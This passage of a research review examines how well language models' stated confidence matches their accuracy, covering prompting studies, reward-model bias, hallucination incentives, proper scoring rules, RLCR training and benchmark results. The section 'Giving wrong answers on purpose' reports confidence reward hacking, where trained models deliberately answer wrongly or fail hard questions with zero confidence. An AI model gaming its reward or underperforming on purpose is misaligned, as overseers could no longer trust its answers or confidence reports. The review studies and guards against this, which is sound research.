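Better prompts improved calibration more than discrimination, and some of the calibration gain came from higher accuracy rather than from changes in stated confidence. When GPT-3.5 reasoned before answering the maths problems, its accuracy rose from 28% to 80% and its ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.10, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.65 to 0.55. Its stated confidence had stayed high, and its accuracy had risen closer to that level. With the same prompt, GPT-4 answered 93.6% of the problems correctly and stated 100% confidence in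 every answer. Its ECE was therefore only 0.064, but its stated confidence could not help identify the 6.4% of answers that were wrong.

Agreement among replies separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did. With five chain-of-thought replies per question from GPT-3.5, agreement had an average AUROC of 0.730, against 0.564 for the confidence stated in a single reply. On the maths problems the figures were 0.927 and 0.548. This is probably the study's best evidence for the sceptical view, because GPT-3.5's replies contained plenty of information about which maths answers were wrong, and its stated confidence reflected almost none of it.

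The method of combining replies affected calibration but barely changed how well confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones. On GPT-4, Pair-Rank had an average ECE of 0.069 and simple agreement had 0.120, but all three methods had AUROCs of 0.67 or 0.68. Token probabilities, which require access to the model's internals, also separated the answers poorly. On GPT-3, they had an AUROC of 0.605, compared with 0.522 for stated confidence.

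### Human phrasing and the taste for confident answers

Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating people, since the round, high numbers resemble patterns that earlier research found in the text such models learn from. This explanation is plausible, but the resemblance is the only evidence for it. They did not test whether changing the training text would change the numbers.

Comparing base models with the assistants built from them gives a rough test of this view. If stated confidence only imitated people, the base models should be at least as overconfident as the assistants. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared both versions of six open models by asking for a percentage of confidence in each of the four options of MMLU questions. The ECE averaged 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the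 post-trained ones in their usual chat format, and the base version did better in all six pairs. Three of the four options are always wrong, which makes the errors larger than they would be for a model's own answers. An ECE of 0.39 is still poor, so imitation may account for much of the problem, but post-training evidently adds to it.

One way it could do so is through the reward. Developers often train a reward model on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred, and then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked two small open models commonsense questions, before and after training on human preferences, and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings covered much of the scale before the training and clustered near the top afterwards.

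The researchers then tested reward models directly, using preferred and rejected responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. They attached a confidence rating to each response, drawn at random from either a high range (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the same response higher when it had a high rating than when it had a low one, whether it was a preferred or a rejected response.

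If this bias causes the overconfidence, removing it should help. Leng and colleagues removed it in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones. In the second, they left the reward model alone and changed how training used its score:

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the response without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 2. A response that scores above average gets a higher reward if its stated confidence is high, and a response that scores below average gets a higher reward if its stated confidence is low.

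Both changes gave lower ECE than ordinary reinforcement learning. On maths word problems, the first change lowered Llama3-8B's ECE by 0.064 and raised its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. Adding requests for confidence to the training prompts while keeping the original reward model gave worse calibration than either change, so the benefit came from the corrected reward rather than from practice at stating numbers.

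That makes a good case that rewards matter, though their effect is less direct than it looks. The ordinary training run made stated confidence worse even though it contained no added requests for confidence, so the reward model would rarely have had a number to score. A more likely explanation is that people prefer assured answers, the reward model learned to favour an assured tone, and the high numbers followed from the tone. This is conjecture, but it would mean that stated confidence is shaped by what people like to read as well as by what they write.

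### Confidence that barely depends on the answer

A measure of an answer's reliability should change when the answer changes. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested this by having a model rate different answers to the same question. They compared the model's probabilities over the possible ratings using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most about 0.69. For Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence was close to 0 for most pairs of answers, with a long tail of pairs that differed more.

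Another test replaced the answer with meaningless padding tokens of the same length. Even with no answer to rate, the models still put most of their probability on high confidence. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three question sets, the AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.50 and 0.56, and telling the models to take their answer into account made little difference.

This would explain some inconsistencies that others have noticed. Wang and Stengel-Eskin describe a model that is 90% confident that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 90% confident that he was born in 1990. They call this suggestibility, a tendency to accept a claim because the prompt contains it. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) describes the same problem across repeated samples, where a model may give one answer with 100% confidence and then a different answer with 95%.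 It adds that researchers do not agree on what stated confidence represents.

However, the claim that stated confidence is "nearly independent of the answer" is too strong. Some of the similarity that Seo and colleagues found is appropriate, because three of the six pairs of options in a four-option question consist of two wrong answers, which deserve the same low confidence. A second reason comes from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, in which Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) blocked the flow of information inside models between parts of the text and found that the stated confidence draws on the tokens of the answer.

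Kim and Kang's result falls in between. They inserted answers they had chosen into a model's reply and had the model write only the probability. Answers that belonged to a different question got an average confidence of 0.183, so confidence did depend on the answer. But a correct answer got only 0.056 more than another model's wrong answer to the same question. Where the model itself had been wrong, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct one. On trivia questions, the usual form of a correct name also got 0.114 more confidence than a listed alternative that was just as correct. Stated confidence can therefore rule out an absurd answer, but it is much less useful for catching a plausible mistake.

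### Claims of ability that change with the wording

In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) looked for a similar weakness in what models claim they can do. They had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each write 136 tasks in science, technology, engineering and medicine that it said it was certain it could solve, and used a second prompt to confirm the claim. Then they altered every task three times. Another model swapped technical terms for equivalent ones, a translation service put the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and a program changed the numbers by about 15% and reordered the lists. The original model had to solve the altered task or mark it as beyond its abilities.

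GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 marked 79% of the altered tasks as beyond their ability, Mistral Large 58% and Claude 46%. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models had memorised similar problems and that their confidence came from this memorisation, so it disappeared when the wording changed. This explanation would fit the imitation view well, because the models' claims of ability would depend on familiar wording rather than actual ability.

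But the study never checked whether the original tasks, or similar ones, were in the training data. It infers memorisation from the change of verdict, which has other possible causes. The alterations may have spoiled some tasks (only 10% were inspected by hand), and the two verdicts came from different prompts, of which only the second invited the model to refuse a task it had been given. One set of figures also looks wrong. On a measure of how often verdicts about near-identical tasks disagree, Claude's overall score is 0.32, which is lower than its score in each of the four fields. The study is decent evidence that claims of ability are unstable, but weak evidence that memorisation is the cause.

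### Why the numbers still separate right from wrong

Imitation explains the distribution of the numbers well, but a habit of writing "90%" would give an AUROC of 0.5. Stated confidence often does better, so the number must vary with something that correlates with being right. GPT-4 averaged 0.627 in Xiong and colleagues' tests, and five small open models averaged 0.702 in Kim and Kang's. Seo and colleagues got much lower figures from models of similar size, perhaps partly because they used letter grades or single digits where Kim and Kang asked for a probability.

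Defenders of the imitation view can reasonably explain why models tend to be more accurate when they state higher confidence. People write about the capital of France without hedging, but add "probably" or "some sources say" when they write about the birthplace of a minor medieval poet. A model that imitates them will be more confident on well-documented subjects, which are also the ones it tends to get right. On this account, its stated confidence depends far more on what it was asked than on the particular answer it gave.

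Kim and Kang's results with supplied answers fit this rather well. In pairs of one correct and one plausible wrong answer to the same question, the correct answer received higher confidence in 32% of pairs, equal confidence in 46% and lower confidence in 22%. Counting ties as half, the correct answer ranked higher 55% of the time, compared with an AUROC of 0.702 across different questions. The comparison is a little unfair because the wrong answers had fooled another model, but the difference is in the direction that the defenders' argument requires.

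Their answer also weakens their view considerably. If confidence is higher on questions that the model usually gets right, then it is a crude measure of reliability, regardless of where the model learned the pattern. They can still make the narrower claim that stated confidence is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right.

These studies also do not show that the variation comes from human hedging. This could be tested on subjects where people are confidently wrong. All five models that Tian and colleagues tested were much worse calibrated on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA than on trivia, as the imitation view predicts. But the result would be the same if a model had learned the misconceptions as facts and its stated confidence tracked how strongly it favored its answer.

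The view is weakest in claiming that stated confidence can only be imitation. Seo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand trivia questions, each paired with a right and a wrong answer, and rewarded higher confidence in the right one. The model's AUROC on new trivia questions rose from 0.562 to 0.770, and its confidence now dropped when padding replaced the answer. This doesn't quite prove their claim that ignoring the answer had caused the overconfidence, because they trained the model to separate right answers from wrong ones, which it can't do for a single question without attending to the answer. But the AUROC also rose on MMLU, from 0.508 to 0.692, although the training included no MMLU questions. A thousand trivia questions can hardly have taught the model the contents of exams in 57 subjects, so it presumably already had information about its mistakes that its stated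 confidence didn't reflect.

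## The view that calibrated confidence has to be trained

On the third view, a model's stated confidence becomes calibrated only through training that scores it. Ordinary training rewards right answers, or replies that people like, and rarely checks whether the stated confidence is accurate. A model may therefore have information about its mistakes that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

The best-known argument about these incentives comes from Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI. It concerns hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact.

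### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations originate in pre-training, and would arise there even if the training text contained no errors. A private person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out if the date wasn't in its training text. But the model has learned that a date usually comes after the words "her birthday is", so it produces one.

To get a lower bound on the error rate, they compare writing statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and false ones. Any base model can do the sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

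$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of false statements the model writes, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{sort}}$ is the share of statements it wrongly sorts as valid or false when half are valid. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ is the model's miscalibration at the cutoff. For birthdays, both subtracted terms should be small, because each person has 364 wrong dates and pre-training tends to make $\delta$ small. In a simplified setting, the bound is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% wrong.

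The term $\delta$ measures the calibration of the model's probabilities for text, not of its stated confidence. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, adds that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. For example, a model that writes "I don't know" where people would have written a date predicts text poorly, but its stated confidence can still match its accuracy.

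Post-training can teach a model to admit ignorance, and various methods reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues blame grading for much of the hallucination that remains. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

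Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade each reply from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

The *Nature* article gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

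Kalai and colleagues also tried a remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%, but also right answers from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy.

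### Making wrong answers cost points

The solution they propose is to charge for mistakes and say so in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the confidence above which the model should answer. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60% certain can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should abstain. At 80% certainty it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 and should answer. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

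| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Answering at 60% certainty | Answering at 80% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The first row is ordinary grading. Some human exams have penalised wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want to add such penalties to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because they think a separate hallucination test would have little influence beside dozens of tests that reward guessing. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can do well at every threshold by guessing when there is no penalty and abstaining more as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, so the model doesn't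 have to state its confidence as a number.

### Objections to the argument

The mathematics of guessing is hard to dispute, but its connection to how models behave is open to question, because benchmarks measure finished models and don't train them. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms by their benchmark scores. This is plausible, but they don't measure how strong the effect is. GPT-5-mini doesn't fit their argument well, because OpenAI built and released it even though it often abstains and accuracy scores penalise abstaining. They also acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, so developers can resist the pressure to guess.

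A better reply is that the same scoring rule is also a common training reward. In the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models (models that write out their reasoning before they answer), developers typically give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which directly encourages the model to guess.

Even so, the argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess gets the same score whether the model says it is "20% sure" or "100% sure", so the model has no incentive to report its confidence honestly or to exaggerate it. High stated confidence must have another cause, such as the preference for confident replies that Leng and colleagues found in reward models.

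Kalai and colleagues raise some difficulties with their own proposal. Users rarely say how harmful a mistake would be, so a test that states the penalty is less like ordinary use. The harm also depends on the subject, since a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

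Search tools don't eliminate hallucinations, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails. But Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations aren't inevitable, since a model can always abstain.

But to abstain at the right times, a model must be able to estimate its chance of being right and act on the estimate. When the prompt stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models in the *Nature* experiment scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Changing the scoring rules alone evidently doesn't calibrate models that are already trained.

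### Scores that reward the true probability

Training can supply the missing incentive with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $c$, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and the first is zero only when $c = p$, so honesty gives the lowest (best) score.

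Many sensible-looking scores don't have this property. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome instead of its square. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty would be 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if the model stated 70% confidence, but only 0.30 if it stated 100%. Training on this score would teach the model to state 100% confidence in any answer that is more likely right than wrong.

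The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. Kadavath and colleagues had used it to train P(IK), so some of the best evidence for the first view already depended on training.

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer elementary maths problems and write its confidence in each answer. The target for each confidence was the model's average accuracy on similar questions. The model remained reasonably well calibrated when they tested it on new types of question.

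This result counts against the imitation view. GPT-3's mathematical abilities differed greatly from people's, so it could not have become calibrated by copying how unsure people sound about such problems. Simply learning to write out its token probabilities or to judge difficulty by the size of the numbers could not account for its performance either.

The weak point of this method is the target. Averaging over similar questions treats them all as equally hard for the model, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, object. Their method needs only to know whether each answer was right. The model answers a question and starts to write its confidence. At that point it has a probability for each of the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and training adjusts these probabilities to reduce

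$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

where $q_i$ is the probability of writing the number $i$, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call this the tokenised Brier score. It is the ordinary Brier score averaged over everything the model might have written. For a true chance $p$, the expected loss is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(\frac{i}{100}-p\right)^2 + p(1-p)$$

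and the model makes this as small as possible by putting all its probability on the number nearest to $p$. If the true chance is two in three, the best thing to write is 67. No one has to tell the model that the chance is two in three, because the target emerges from many questions marked right or wrong.

Li and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. They tested the models on HotpotQA and on four other sets, which cover trivia, maths word problems, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and questions that leave their reasoning steps implicit. The table gives ECE before and after training.

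| Model | HotpotQA | Average of the four other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |

The comparison also included two earlier training methods and an average of the confidence in three replies. ConfTuner had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. Both exceptions involved Qwen, which improved much less than the other two models and remained badly calibrated even on the questions it had trained on. So a proper scoring rule determines which confidence is best, but training may still leave a model far from it.

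Models trained to state their confidence as a percentage were still better than the comparison methods at separating right answers from wrong ones when they had to say "high", "medium" or "low" instead. They had evidently learned more than a habit of writing lower numbers.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

ConfTuner scores the confidence and takes the answer as given. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) aims to improve both during the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, using a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

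The model first reasons about the question and gives an answer. It then writes an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, followed by a confidence between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer and computes the reward

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $c$ is the stated confidence. The training software samples 32 such responses to each question and adjusts the weights so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely. (A further reward encourages the model to keep the parts of its response in order.)

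A right answer at 70% confidence earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, and a wrong one at 70% costs 0.49. At 100% confidence, a right answer earns the full point and a wrong one costs a full point. For an answer with a true chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The best report is therefore $c = p$, which gives an average reward of $p^2$. When $p$ is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives 0.49 on average, while reporting 1 gives 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. The paper's main theoretical result is that this reward involves no trade-off between calibration and accuracy.

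Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each accompanied by eight paragraphs. Answering a question required facts from two paragraphs, and they had removed both from a third of the questions and one from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six other question sets covering trivia, obscure facts, commonsense, graduate-level science and two levels of maths.

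For comparison, they trained the same base model with a reward for correctness only. They measured its confidence in several ways: by asking for a number, by averaging the token probabilities in its answer, and by training a second model of the same size to classify its answers as right or wrong. The table gives accuracy, AUROC and ECE, in that order.

| Method | HotpotQA | Average of six other sets |
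|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% / 0.54 / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% / 0.50 / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.50 / 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 63.0% / 0.72 / 0.36 | 53.9% / 0.60 / 0.42 |
| Correctness reward, second model | 63.0% / 0.66 / 0.07 | 53.9% / 0.58 / 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% / 0.69 / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.68 / 0.21 |

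When trained with the correctness reward alone, the model got exactly the figures on HotpotQA that it would get by claiming 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was lower than the base model's only because it answered more questions correctly. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point and nearly removed the calibration error there. Its improvement in AUROC, from 0.50 to 0.69, matters more, because rescaling could not have produced it. On unfamiliar questions the ECE was about half the base model's but still large, at 0.21. On HotpotQA, the correctness-trained model's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR did, so that model already contained at least some of the information but did not express it in its stated confidence.

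The RLCR model had also learned to write an analysis of its uncertainty, and this, rather than the reward, might have caused the improvement. Damani and colleagues tested this by asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis, and by leaving it out of the RLCR model's replies. The correctness-trained model's ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34 with the analysis, while the RLCR model's was 0.09 without it. Most of the gain therefore came from the reward, although the analysis helped on the other question sets too.

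The results for maths are less favourable to RLCR. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR matched the correctness reward in accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. But the second model, a classifier, reached the same ECE with a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). A developer who can run two models may do as well that way on familiar problems. On other subjects RLCR did slightly better, with an ECE of 0.25 against 0.27 for the better of two such classifiers.

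Damani and colleagues got better results in maths by first fine-tuning the model on 500 analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The AUROC rose to 0.78 and the ECE was the lowest of all the methods, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. They suspect the extra fine-tuning made the model lose some of its earlier knowledge.

Training also made confidence more consistent across answers. If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences in the competing answers should add up to no more than 100%, but one untrained model was 90% sure of each of two birth years for the same actor. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's confidences in competing answers added up to about 100%. On unfamiliar questions they exceeded 100%, though by less than the correctness-trained model's did. Weighting each sampled answer's vote by its stated confidence also gave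 higher accuracy than a simple majority vote.

### Giving wrong answers on purpose

Without the standalone $z$ term in the RLCR reward, the training can fail completely. If the reward is only the Brier term, $-(c-z)^2$, an honest attempt at a question with a 70% chance of success scores −0.21 on average. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated and scores 0, the highest possible score.

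Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with various rewards on two sets of maths problems and two versions of HotpotQA. When the reward was only the Brier term or only the logarithmic score, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. Models trained on rewards open to hacking sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which the grading counted as wrong.

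A model can also hack the reward on only some questions. If the Brier term counts double, the reward is $z - 2(c-z)^2$, and an honest attempt gets an average reward of $p(2p-1)$. This is positive for questions the model is more likely than not to get right and negative for the rest. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of 0, so the model should try the easy questions and deliberately fail the hard ones. The table shows accuracy by difficulty on the version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

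| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus double Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double Brier term, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as the theory predicts. But the same reward drove accuracy to nearly zero on one of the maths sets and barely reduced it on the other, even on problems that the model usually got wrong. The calculation shows where a model could gain by cheating, but not whether it will learn to do so in training.

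Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. The first requirement is that honesty pays, which for smooth rewards means that

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0$$

for every $c$ between 0 and 1. This also ensures that more confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one. The second requirement is that $f(c)$ is at least as large as $g(c)$ as $c$ approaches 0. In other words, a right answer that the model had no confidence in must be worth at least as much as a wrong answer that it had no confidence in.

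It's enough to check this at zero confidence. The average reward for an honest model is $V(p) = p\,f(p) + (1-p)\,g(p)$, and under the first requirement its slope is $f(p) - g(p)$. The slope never decreases as $p$ rises, so if it is at least zero at $p = 0$, it is at least zero everywhere. A better chance of being right then never lowers the average reward, so the model gains nothing by giving a worse answer.

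RLCR passes because right and wrong answers both get a reward of 0 at zero confidence, so the right answer doesn't score lower. The Brier term alone fails because a right answer given with zero confidence scores −1, while a wrong one scores 0. Doubling the Brier term in RLCR also fails, because the right answer gains one point for being correct and loses two, which again leaves it at −1.

Damani and colleagues had found the corresponding rule for rewards that add a fixed bonus for being right. At every confidence level, the bonus must be at least as large as the calibration penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one. The logarithmic score's penalty grows without limit, so no bonus is large enough unless the developer keeps confidence away from 0 and 1. Tan and colleagues saw no sign of hacking when they reduced the weight of the logarithmic score so that it was safe for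 any confidence above about 0.5%.

They also show that RLCR and the penalties proposed by Kalai and colleagues belong to the same family. Stating a confidence of $c$ is like agreeing to answer at every threshold $t$ below $c$ and to abstain at every threshold above it. Suppose that an examiner draws the threshold at random, with density $2(1-t)$, so that low thresholds are more common. A right answer then earns on average

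$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2$$

and a wrong one costs

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = c^2$$

These are exactly the RLCR rewards, so RLCR in effect trains a model on the exam that Kalai and colleagues designed, but without stating the penalty in advance.

Safe rewards all make $c = p$ the best report, but they can still lead to different mistakes because some penalize overstated confidence more heavily and others penalize understated confidence more heavily. Tan and colleagues ordered eight of them by this difference and found that the models' errors generally followed the same order, from overconfidence with the correctness reward to better calibration or more caution at the other end. A developer could use this order to choose whether a model errs toward overconfidence or caution when training leaves it imperfectly calibrated.

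Safety in this sense only removes the incentive to answer wrongly. The most cautious of the eight rewards meets both requirements, but accuracy on the easier problems in one maths set was 33% with this reward, compared with 53% with the correctness reward.

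## How well stated confidence matches accuracy in current models

Most of the evidence on current models comes from outside researchers. The best models' stated confidence now matches their accuracy fairly well on average. But the same model can be far too confident on one set of questions and not confident enough on another, and its calibration score also depends on how the researchers measured it.

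### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares frontier models on 200 multiple-choice questions. ffrench-Constant wrote the questions by hand, and the team keeps them private so that they can't end up in training data. They are split evenly among four kinds: spatial puzzles, calculations in which one rounding slip gives a plausible wrong answer, exact recall of words from well-known books, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

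Each model answered every question three times, each time picking one of four options and giving a probability from 0 to 100 that it was right. The baseline is the average Brier score for picking at random and always stating 25%, which is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the score a model would get if it stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

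| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
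| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (low effort) | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
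| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The last five models did worse than the random baseline, but that baseline is hard to beat. A random guesser that states 25% confidence is wrong three times in four, so it earns a good Brier score even though its answers are useless. A model that is right 67% of the time and always states 67% is perfectly calibrated, yet its score of 0.22 is worse than the guesser's. By the second yardstick, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash do slightly better than the baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro matches it, and Claude Sonnet 4 does slightly worse. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does clearly badly. It stated a confidence either near 25% or above 80% for nearly all its answers, and the high-confidence answers were often wrong.

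The paper's main finding is that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. At the top of the table, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have Brier scores that differ only before rounding, but Gemini owes much of its score to being right more often. A constant confidence estimate would have given Gemini 0.143. Varying its confidence from answer to answer lowered that score by 0.040, while Opus lowered its own constant-estimate score by 0.079. The difference is clearer lower in the table, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both right about 69% of the time but had Brier scores of 0.145 and 0.213.

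Both Claude lines improved with each release, whereas Flash-Lite did worse than Google's older models. The human in the table was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, so the near tie with the best models is weak evidence about people in general. On the unknowable questions, the better models mostly stated 25% but guessed right far more often than that. Perhaps the answer options contained hints, although the volunteer got only 28% of these questions right. The newest models tested are Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, so the ranking doesn't cover later models.

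### Hard and easy questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven somewhat older models with a preregistered analysis plan. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. The gap depends on the mix of questions (weighting the six tests equally gives about 80% confidence and 73% accuracy), and it averages together cases of overconfidence and underconfidence. The table shows averages over the eleven models.

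| Test | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 91% | 96% |
| SAT reading passages | 82% | 94% |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 92% | 82% |
| LSAT logic puzzles | 84% | 59% |
| LifeEval (guessing ages at death) | 61% | 53% |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers, about half made up) | 69% | 52% |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest tests and overconfident on the rest. Psychologists have observed the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. If confidence is noisy and varies less than accuracy does, it will be too high where accuracy is low and too low where accuracy is high, even without vanity or wishful thinking.

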